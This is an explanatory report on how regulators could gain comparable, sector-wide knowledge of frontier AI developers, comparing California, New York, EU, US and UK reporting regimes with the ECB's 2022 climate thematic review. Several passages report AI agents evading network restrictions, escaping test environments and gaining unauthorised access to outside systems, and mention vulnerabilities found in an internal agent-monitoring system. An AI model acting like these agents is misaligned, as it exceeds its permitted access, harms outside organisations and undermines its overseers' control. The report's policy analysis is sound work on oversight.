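# How Regulators Can Build Sector-Wide Visibility into Frontier AI Capabilities

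## What would it mean for a regulator to see the whole frontier AI sector?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Governments have begun to regulate them, but the companies hold most of the information a regulator needs about what the newest models can do and how carefully they are built. A regulator has sector-wide visibility when it has current and comparable knowledge of all these firms, including the risks that appear only when it views them together. Bank supervisors have long wanted the same kind of knowledge about banks and have built tools to get it.

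Few companies develop frontier AI. Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as examples, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, counts roughly five frontier labs. The list is longer if it includes every company with a frontier safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the chipmaker Nvidia. None of the twelve was Chinese, so a regulator that could see all of them perfectly would still miss part of the field.

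A model's capabilities are the things a competent person can get it to do. Regulators worry most about the dangerous ones. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives as examples help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some forms of autonomous behaviour. Many developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger precautions.

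A safety practice is something a company does to manage the danger. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) covers nine, including tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring for misuse, and security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Newer practices apply to AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) that a developer runs on its internal systems. They include monitoring what the agents do and limiting what they can access. A company with a middling model and no monitoring may be more dangerous than a rival with a stronger model and good controls.

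### What only the companies know

The most capable AI model at any given time is often one the public cannot use. A developer may use a new model for its own coding and research well before releasing it, a practice called internal deployment, and may never release it.

Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* recounts one such case. On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the chief executives of five systemically important banks to brief them on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had declined to release the model publicly after its internal tests showed that it could find hidden software flaws at a scale and speed beyond any existing tool or human effort. In Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described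 the company as agreeing to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". The officials were relying on what Anthropic itself had found.

Publication closes only part of this gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot share all its safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead given METR staff access like that of its own employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep useful information from competitors.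 That motive is reasonable, but the redactions leave other governments, rivals and researchers unable to check the reasoning.

### Supervision, rules and tests

Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes supervision, defined by robust powers to gather information and discretion over how to act on it. The model comes from banking. A bank supervisor can read internal documents and risk assessments, interview employees at any level, look at new products before launch, and require changes when something looks wrong. The supervisor can raise a concern privately, delay a launch or take formal enforcement action, but the bank still runs itself. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, describe an unequal division of work in which bankers keep the front-line management of risk, while the government cannot give up responsibility for the risk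 that remains.

A regulator that sets a fixed rule specifies the required conduct in advance, for instance that every developer must test its models by a named protocol. Schuett and colleagues grant that such rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce. But rules also go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. A broad principle, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, lasts longer, but someone must judge whether a company has met it. Schuett and colleagues would therefore begin with principles under close oversight and move towards rules as officials learn.

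*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that builds on Wills's work, adds a reason to distrust formulaic reporting. The more predictable a report is, the more easily a company can optimise for it while ignoring its purpose, whereas it is harder to prepare for an official who may ask for anything.

Supervision also differs from a one-off test before release, the form that most outside scrutiny of AI has taken. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and could not put an upper bound on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. METR also judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on trends from earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. A test like this also comes late.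 Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, and that many depend as much on a company's controls as on the model. Apollo has an interest here, since it tests models for a living and wants the deeper access it recommends, but events in 2026, described next, have supported its argument.

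Supervisory access can reveal things that outside testing would miss. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This shows that such work is possible, but one person's work at one company is weak evidence for a general claim.

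Wills argues for supervision because officials do not know which rules to write. Supervision would let them learn, keep an early-warning system running and hold off on rigid requirements until the evidence calls for them. The law would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could at first spread good safety practice from one developer to another and later, if they found serious danger, delay a release or revoke a licence.

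When Wills wrote this, he could call many of the gravest risks speculative. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put California's frontier AI law into practice, describes once-hypothetical risks as now documented. It cites models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. This weakens the argument for patience and strengthens the one for early warning.

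Wills concedes that discretion can lead to arbitrary or biased decisions, and that companies may not know what compliance requires. Supervisors may become too deferential to an industry that pays far better than government does, or they may block useful inventions. The files they hold would be a target for hackers. He would therefore use supervision only where no other approach can reach the goal, where the goal outweighs the danger of trusting officials with discretion, and where supervision could actually work. The stakes of frontier AI are clearly high enough to meet the second condition. It is harder to say whether officials could understand these companies well enough to meet the third, and Wills argues that they could mainly by analogy with aviation, nuclear power, medicines and banking. The LessWrong essay acknowledges that this method is weak, because a regime may exist in another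 industry for political reasons and not because it works.

### One firm and the whole sector

A supervisor could know each developer well and still miss something important about all of them. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said bank supervisors had made this mistake. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* says that supervisors had looked closely at individual banks but neglected the risks that arose between them, and that they later gave more attention to examinations covering several banks at once. It says AI probably has no close equivalent yet, since harm from different companies' agents interacting is still speculative. But a sector-level risk need not spread from firm to firm the way a bank run does, and sometimes it can be seen only by comparing firms.

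A regulator that sees the whole sector could recognise a weakness that several developers share. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing internally got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI's disclosure of the incident prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An official examining only OpenAI would have treated the incident as OpenAI's problem, and even the two disclosures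 together do not show what other developers would have found in their own records.

A developer can also pull far ahead without anyone outside noticing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, a regulator would want to know whether every leading developer was in the same position or one was many months ahead, because in the second case that company's precautions would matter far more than the others'. A review of one company could not answer that question, even with deep access.

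For the last example, suppose two developers measure their models' hacking skills differently. One gives its model a single attempt at each task and reports that it solved few of them. The other allows ten attempts, with better tools and more computing power, and reports a much higher score on different tasks. Both reports could be accurate, but a regulator comparing them could not tell which model was more dangerous. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) describes this difficulty in Europe, where the AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models using definitions that providers partly set for themselves. Companies decide what counts as safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they need not disclose these as decisions.

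Bank supervisors use three tools to compare firms. In a thematic review, which US supervisors call a horizontal review, officials examine one topic at several firms with the same scope and questions to learn whether a weakness at one firm also exists at the others. In a data call, officials require several firms to report the same data by a deadline, in a set form and with common definitions, to learn where the whole sector stands on a given date. In peer benchmarking, officials compare firms on a common measure to find outliers and learn whether the firm itself or its way of measuring explains the gap.

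Wills already supports one of these, horizontal examinations, but as one way to stop supervisors from growing too close to a single company.

### Banks have units

All three tools come from banking, where losses and capital, the owners' funds that absorb them, are both measured in money. Banks also have agreed measures of risk, such as Value at Risk, the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period at a chosen level of probability. Nuclear engineers have core damage frequency, an estimate of how often a reactor's core would suffer serious damage. The LessWrong essay calls the lack of any such agreed measure of a model's safety the most important flaw in the comparison between AI and these industries.

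The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, also calls the measurement of AI safety "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. That document is older, but the problem persists. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

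US bank supervisors have units for measuring risk but no agreed target. Tarullo (2026) notes that Congress has never specified how safe they should try to make banks. Eliminating all risk would choke off lending, so supervisors have always used their own judgment about how much to accept. AI officials lack the units as well as an agreed target.

The LessWrong essay concludes that the lack of agreed measures strengthens the case for flexible supervision over fixed rules. This seems right for a single company, because an official can ask why the staff thought a model was safe and press them on the answer. Comparing companies is harder, though the lack of agreed measures affects some of the three tools more than others. In a thematic review, officials can learn something useful without a common score by asking every developer whether its monitors cover all its internal agents. A data call can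 collect counts, such as the number of times an agent accessed a system it should not have, provided that everyone counts the same events. Peer benchmarking needs a shared measure of whatever is being compared, and nobody yet has one for how dangerous a model is.

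## What do governments learn from AI developers today?

California and the European Union require frontier AI developers to file reports, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027. The US federal government and the United Kingdom mostly test models that developers agree to share. In every case, a company discloses information about itself, so officials must combine the disclosures to see the whole sector.

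### What California collects

The main US law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply to large frontier developers.

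A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from the model evading its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased weights, and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also follow the framework, and if it does not, only the state attorney general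 can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

When a developer deploys a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers' reports contain little more than the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the unredacted text for five years, but the law creates no routine procedure for officials to read it.

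Developers also send two kinds of information confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

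From January 1, 2027, the office must give the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report does not draw on the internal-use summaries. Because there are so few leading developers, the office may also struggle to write an informative report without revealing which company it is describing.

In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed two laws on AI auditing, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

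### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, so a company can largely send the same documents to both.

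One difference between the New York and California rules is the reporting deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from discovery. In a case like OpenAI's, where engineers were slow to understand what they had seen, the two reporting periods might start weeks apart.

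New York has also created a specialised office, which California has not. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) names it, sits inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and large developers must register by January 1.

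To register, a company must file a disclosure statement that names its main owners and its contacts for official inquiries, and renew it every two years. Large developers also share the office's running costs. The ownership details reveal little about safety, but the office decides the form of the statement and what else it must contain, and it may write rules that add reporting requirements. California's emergency office has no comparable power. In principle, New York's office could use its power to ask every large developer the same questions.

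The New York office must also approve any departure from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, and it may share those summaries with other government bodies. California's equivalent clause mentions incident reports and employee complaints but not the summaries. But New York's act gives the office no right to enter a company, read its files or interview its staff. It provides only for a company contact to receive the office's questions, so the office has much less access than a bank supervisor does.

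AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a similar law, which takes effect in 2027. Unlike the other two, it requires outside evaluation.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any US state law, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

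The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out what developers report to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and a provider that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a model report on its capabilities, the tests the company ran and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. A first incident report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

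A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act, but it can choose how to show that it does, so its documents may look quite different from those of signatories. Meta declined to sign when the code appeared, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission also has powers that neither state office has. It can require a provider to hand over documents and information. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it through the provider's programming interface or to its source code. It can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not enforce these rules against providers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, and four months is too short to judge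 how much it will learn this way.

### What Washington and London see

After Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026, the White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary framework, under which participating companies can give the government early access to their models. The US Commerce Department proposed a mandatory reporting rule in 2024, but it never took effect.

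Developers also give the government access to their models through agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI can therefore test models from five developers before public release, with attention to national security. These developers account for much of the frontier, but Meta is not among them.

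Developers voluntarily give Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, access to their models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of tests, begun in November 2023, of abilities that matter for national security and public safety. The report is the closest any government has come to publishing a view of the sector over time, because one team tested many models and looked for trends across them.

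Federal policy could also reduce what the states learn. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If the federal government overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting duties, US officials would have to rely on what companies volunteered.

| Arrangement | Who reports | What, and to whom | How often | Is internal deployment covered? | Can officials compare two developers? |
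|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers using over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Frameworks and transparency reports to the public; incidents and internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Yearly framework review; report at each deployment; incidents within 15 days; summaries every three months or on the company's own schedule | Partly, through summaries of the company's own assessments | Poorly: companies choose their own tests and formats |
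| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but to an office in the Department of Financial Services; also ownership details | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Partly, as in California | Poorly at first, but the office can write common forms |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Providers of models on the EU market above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Frameworks, model reports and serious incidents to the AI Office | Model report at release, then usually every six months for top models; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Weakly: the duties attach to models on the market | Partly: signatories cover the same topics but choose their own tests |
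| US federal agreements (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Models for testing by CAISI | Before release, as agreed | Only if a company offers the model | Yes, where CAISI runs the same tests |
| UK AI Security Institute (voluntary) | Developers that grant access | Models for testing by the institute | As agreed | Only if a company offers the model | Yes, where the institute runs the same tests |

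### Filings that do not line up

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. But a California Assembly (2025) committee analysis observed that the bill prescribed no particular standards for the disclosures. Each developer has to explain whether and how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, but it defines its own thresholds and picks its own tests, so two companies can both comply in full without their reports being comparable.

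The incident reports are easier to compare. California and New York both require a form with the same four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event was associated with internal use of a model. An official could count the reports and see how many involved internal use. But the counts would depend on how readily each company decides that an event qualifies, and a careful company with good monitoring might well report more incidents than a careless one.

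Government testing avoids part of this problem because CAISI or the UK institute can give several models the same tasks under the same conditions. The results are the best evidence now available for comparing capabilities, but testing a model provides much less evidence about the company's own controls.

### Models that never leave the company

Much of the reporting begins only when a company deploys a model. California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This includes a restricted release to a few business partners for their own use, but not giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it.

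A developer might finish a model in January, use it for its own coding and research, and release it in June with a transparency report. By then, the model would have spent five months helping to build its successor. If the company never released the model, it would never have to publish a transparency report for it. Outside testing in February would not change whether or when the report was due.

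The three-monthly summaries are meant to fill this gap, and California's lawmakers deserve some credit for including them when most discussion of AI rules was about public release. But much of the gap remains. A company must send a summary of "any assessment" it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the content depends on what the company chose to assess. Neither state specifies what a summary must contain, or requires it to name the models in use or their purposes. The framework must cover how the company reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law does not define. In California, a company could also propose a slower schedule, as long as it is reasonable.

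The revenue test creates another gap. A company that kept its best models to itself and sold little could spend billions of dollars on training without reaching $500 million in revenue. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to provide a framework or internal-use summaries, so officials would know less about it than about developers above the threshold. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and the revenue threshold needs review.

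In the EU, the duties apply to models that a provider places on the market. The AI Act's preamble excludes a provider's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only writes code for its developer might be excluded. The Code of Practice commits signatories to managing risk throughout a model's life, including before release, but the model report is due only at release.

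Lawmakers tied reporting to deployment because a release is a public event with a date, so everyone can tell whether a report is late. Internal use begins gradually, as engineers try one version of a model and then another, and a duty to report every version would overwhelm a small office. A workable trigger for reporting internal use would need some other marker, such as the first time a model works unsupervised on the company's own systems or passes a set level of capability. Officials would then depend on the company to notice that it had reached the marker, whereas they can see a public release for themselves.

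### Which incidents count

California and New York use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. Three parts require serious harm to have happened already: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

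This list is narrow. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, its developer would have to report the theft itself only if it led to death or injury. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider version that also counts property damage, but only to decide which employees it protects. Europe's code treats the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day reporting deadline.

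OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face in summer 2026. The intrusion caused no reported deaths or injuries, so only the fourth part of the definition could apply. That part would have required a report only if evading a network restriction amounted to deceiving the company and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and a company's lawyers could argue against both. The European duties might not have applied either, because the agents were still in training and testing.

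The governor of California evidently shared the doubt. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued on September 18, asked state agencies how to widen the definition to cover recently reported loss-of-control incidents. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It recommended wider incident reporting and baseline standards set by the state, but these recommendations are not law.

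A wider definition of an incident would not help regulators learn about incidents that nobody has noticed. Anthropic searched its test records for similar cases only after OpenAI had publicly disclosed its own. Neither state requires such searches, and California's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident. A developer that never searches its records therefore has nothing to report, and appears safer than a developer that finds and reports incidents.

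### What the Carnegie study recommends

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, came out in November 2026, before California had produced its first annual incident report. Singer and colleagues defend the law's basic design. Officials may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies check the claims.

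The study recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research that produces better AI. It also identifies choices that the state must make early because later practice will build on them, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. Other governments face the same choices, since New York and Illinois have already modelled laws on California's.

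Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Carnegie study disagree about how much checking the law allows, and the wording of SB 53 better supports Americans for Responsible Innovation. The attorney general can sue a developer for a materially false statement, and California's emergency office must review the incident reports it receives, but neither has a routine way to find out whether a framework describes what happens inside a company. The study's first recommendation implies that the "verify" part of "trust but verify" still has to be built. The study's contributors have varied experience of the subject, and some have an interest in it. One has since joined the emergency office, another has gone to Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group now works at OpenAI.

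### What no government receives

None of these arrangements gives any government a current list of the most capable models that each developer is using internally. California officials may read that a company assessed the risk from internal use as low, without learning how many such models it has or how far they surpass its released products. CAISI and the UK institute can test an unreleased model if a company offers it, but they cannot compare every developer's best model at a single point in time, because each company decides what to share and when.

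Governments learn even less about safety practices. Developers publish how they intend to monitor and restrict their models, but they do not have to tell any of these offices what share of their internal agents' work they monitor, how often an agent exceeds its permissions or how long it takes someone to notice. They also do not have to report how much AI is speeding up their own research. METR could study this at Anthropic only because the company gave it access.

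The existing information is also scattered. California holds internal-use summaries, the AI Office holds model reports, and CAISI and the UK institute hold test results. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that US states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Even then, the reports would differ in what they cover and how.

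## How does a bank supervisor run a thematic review?

In a thematic review, officials write the questions, put them to every firm and grade the answers on one scale. By contrast, AI developers that file reports in California or Europe largely choose their own tests and wording. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, carried out a thematic review of climate and environmental risk in 2022. Its published documents cover the whole process, from the choice of topic to the penalties that two banks incurred about three years after the findings.

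Banks face climate risk mainly through their borrowers. Supervisors call it physical risk when a flood destroys the houses that secure a bank's mortgages, and transition risk when tighter climate policy makes it harder for a coal-fired power company to repay its loans. In 2019, less than a quarter of euro area banks had considered how these risks affected their risk management, according to *Banks have made good progress in managing climate and nature risks* (2025) by Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board.

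### Choosing the topic and the banks

The ECB sets its supervisory priorities for three years at a time, and the climate review followed from the 2022 to 2024 priorities. The ECB published the latest set, *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), on November 19.

The ECB told banks what it expected long before it examined them. In November 2020 it published a guide with 13 expectations, including on strategy, lending and the duties of the board. In early 2021 it asked banks to assess themselves against the guide and submit plans for improvement. The ECB noted in *Walking the talk* (2022), its report on the later review, that no bank came close to meeting all the expectations. Officials also learned that they had asked too little in this first attempt. They had mostly checked whether a bank had sound practices, but many of those practices covered only some of the bank's loans, countries or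 risks.

The 2022 review covered 186 banks with combined assets of €25 trillion. Of these, 107 were large banks that the ECB supervises directly. National authorities in eight countries assessed the other 79, which were smaller. Supervisors with too few staff to review every bank can review a sample, but then they cannot tell whether the other banks have the same weaknesses.

### Questions, documents and client files

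Every large bank answered four core sets of questions: which climate risks were large enough to matter to it, how they affected its strategy, who was responsible for them, and how it managed them. The ECB then added questions suited to each bank's business. It examined lending risk at 94 of the large banks, operational risk (losses from failed processes, lawsuits or outside events) at 50, and market risk at 19. This let the ECB compare all the large banks on the core questions without making every bank answer questions that barely applied to it.

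Banks filled in a questionnaire and sent supporting documents, such as internal policies. A written policy is weak evidence of what loan officers do, so the supervisors also looked at real cases. They picked several of a bank's largest clients that seemed exposed to climate risk and asked for their files. To find such clients, the ECB compared companies' production plans for the next five years with a path to net-zero emissions by 2050. Its anonymised example is a power company that expanded its coal capacity in 2021 and had no firm plans to build anything else until 2025. Supervisors interviewed the bank about its clients and checked the answers against the credit files to see whether the bank had noticed the risk and acted on it.

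On-site inspections, in which supervisors work at a bank's premises, can go deeper still. Some thematic reviews include them, but the ECB kept them separate in 2022. Its slides for a meeting with bankers, also called *Walking the talk* (2023), distinguish sector-wide exercises, such as the thematic review and a climate stress test, from targeted work, such as inspections and a closer look at commercial property loans.

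### Grading on one scale

Supervisors graded each bank's practices on soundness, comprehensiveness and effectiveness. Soundness ran from "red flag" through "basic" and "emerging" to "leading". Comprehensiveness depended on how much of the bank's exposed business a practice covered, and effectiveness on whether staff carried it out. The ECB gives the example of a mortgage lender that manages transition risk only for its few corporate clients. Even if its methods are advanced, it has a major gap because most of its lending is in mortgages.

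Different teams examine different banks, so a difference in grades may only mean that one team was stricter. Supervisors therefore commonly take draft grades to a central panel, which compares similar answers from different banks and questions any grade that looks out of line. A written scale helps, but two careful people can still disagree about whether a practice is "emerging" or "leading".

### What the comparison revealed

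The headline result was that more than 85% of the large banks had at least basic practices in most areas. The ECB's slides define this as having them for at least half of its expectations, so a bank could count towards the 85% with nothing in place for many of the others.

The review found that about 10% of the banks had made no material progress in a year, and most of these had no clear lines of responsibility for climate risk. An examiner who looked at only one of these banks might have accepted the excuse that the subject was new and the data poor, but the bank's competitors had made progress despite the same difficulties.

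It also exposed weaknesses that almost every bank shared. The ECB found blind spots in 96% of the large banks' efforts to identify their risks, and considered 60% of these to be major gaps. Twenty-one banks had not reported climate risk as material, and none of them had fully checked its main portfolios and types of risk. This gives supervisors good reason to doubt all 21 banks' claims of low exposure, although any one claim could well be true.

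Finally, officials could see how practices varied across banks. They found leading practices in 25 of the 30 areas they examined, and a quarter of the banks had at least one. This made it harder for a bank to argue that the ECB's expectations were impossible to meet, because some competitor was usually meeting them already. The ECB also used the findings in a public collection of good practices, released with its report on November 2, 2022.

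Client files and other evidence of what banks did in practice showed that 55% of the banks had written policies but had not put them into effect. Some had declared relevant clients out of scope, and others had made loan decisions without considering information they already held. A survey of written policies alone would have made these banks look much better than they were.

### Letters, deadlines and penalties

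Supervisors discussed the results with each bank and then sent it a private letter. The public report gave the sector's results without naming the weak banks, so a bank could see how it compared with the others without its depositors and investors finding out. The average letter to a large bank listed about 25 shortcomings, or roughly 2,700 across the 107 banks, each with its own deadline. The ECB adopted the deadlines in a bank's own plan if the plan was adequate and reasonably quick, and otherwise set them itself.

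By the end of March 2023, banks had to complete, at a minimum, a sound assessment of which climate risks mattered to them. They had to build those risks into their strategy, governance and risk management by the end of 2023, and meet all the remaining expectations by the end of 2024. The ECB also imposed binding requirements on more than 30 banks with severe weaknesses. For a small number of banks, the findings affected the annual supervisory score that helps determine how much capital a bank must hold.

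The ECB followed up on the deadlines. After the first, it issued 28 binding decisions, 22 of which threatened daily penalties, as Elderson reported in July 2025. After the second, it issued decisions against nine banks that still lacked the basics. Few banks have had to pay. The ECB (2025) charged ABANCA, a Spanish bank, €187,650 in November for failing to assess its climate risks adequately. The ECB (2026) charged Crédit Agricole, a far larger French bank, €7,551,050 in February, or about €100,000 a day, for missing a similar requirement by 75 days.

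Banks improved against the 2022 standards. The share with leading practices rose from 3% to 56% by the end of 2024, and the share with no practices at all fell from 25% to 5%. However, Elderson's figures count a practice as leading even if it covers only part of a bank's business, and the 2022 review found that no bank's practices covered all its material climate risks. Elderson credits the ECB's programme for the progress, which is plausible because banks had instructions with deadlines and reason to fear missing them. But there was no comparable group of banks outside the programme, and new European legislation on climate planning was also on the way.

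In October 2025, Elderson announced in *From charting the course to staying the course* that climate supervision would move to routine monitoring of each bank, with supervisory teams checking that their banks corrected the remaining findings.

### What a common scope costs

The whole exercise was slow. The ECB published its findings two years after its guide, and the last deadline came two years after that. It did not announce Crédit Agricole's penalty for a 2024 failure until February 2026. Some of this delay was deliberate, since banks needed time to collect data and train staff. But even the review itself took ten months to produce a report, counting from January 1, 2022, the reference date for the ECB's list of banks. By then some of the practices it described had probably changed.

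The review was also shallower at each bank than a dedicated examination would have been. Supervisors looked at the files of several large clients per bank, so they could tell that a policy had failed but not how often. Some of this is unavoidable, because a fixed number of staff have less time for each bank when a review covers more of them.

Publishing the expectations early had a similar drawback. It was fair to the banks and gave them a head start, but it also told them which documents supervisors would want to see. A bank short of time could write the policy first and leave applying it until later, which may help explain why so many did so.

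Officials must also choose a theme before they know what they will find, so they can learn a lot about climate risk while a different danger grows at the same banks. Three-year priorities give supervisors time to train specialists and banks time to prepare, but the ECB has to leave room in its plans for unforeseen problems.

### The American version

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the largest US banks through horizontal reviews, continuous monitoring and firm-specific examinations. A team assigned to each bank monitors it through meetings, internal reports and financial data, and examines matters particular to that bank. Monitoring can alert officials to a problem at one bank, a horizontal review can establish whether others share it, and a firm-specific examination can then investigate the worst case in depth.

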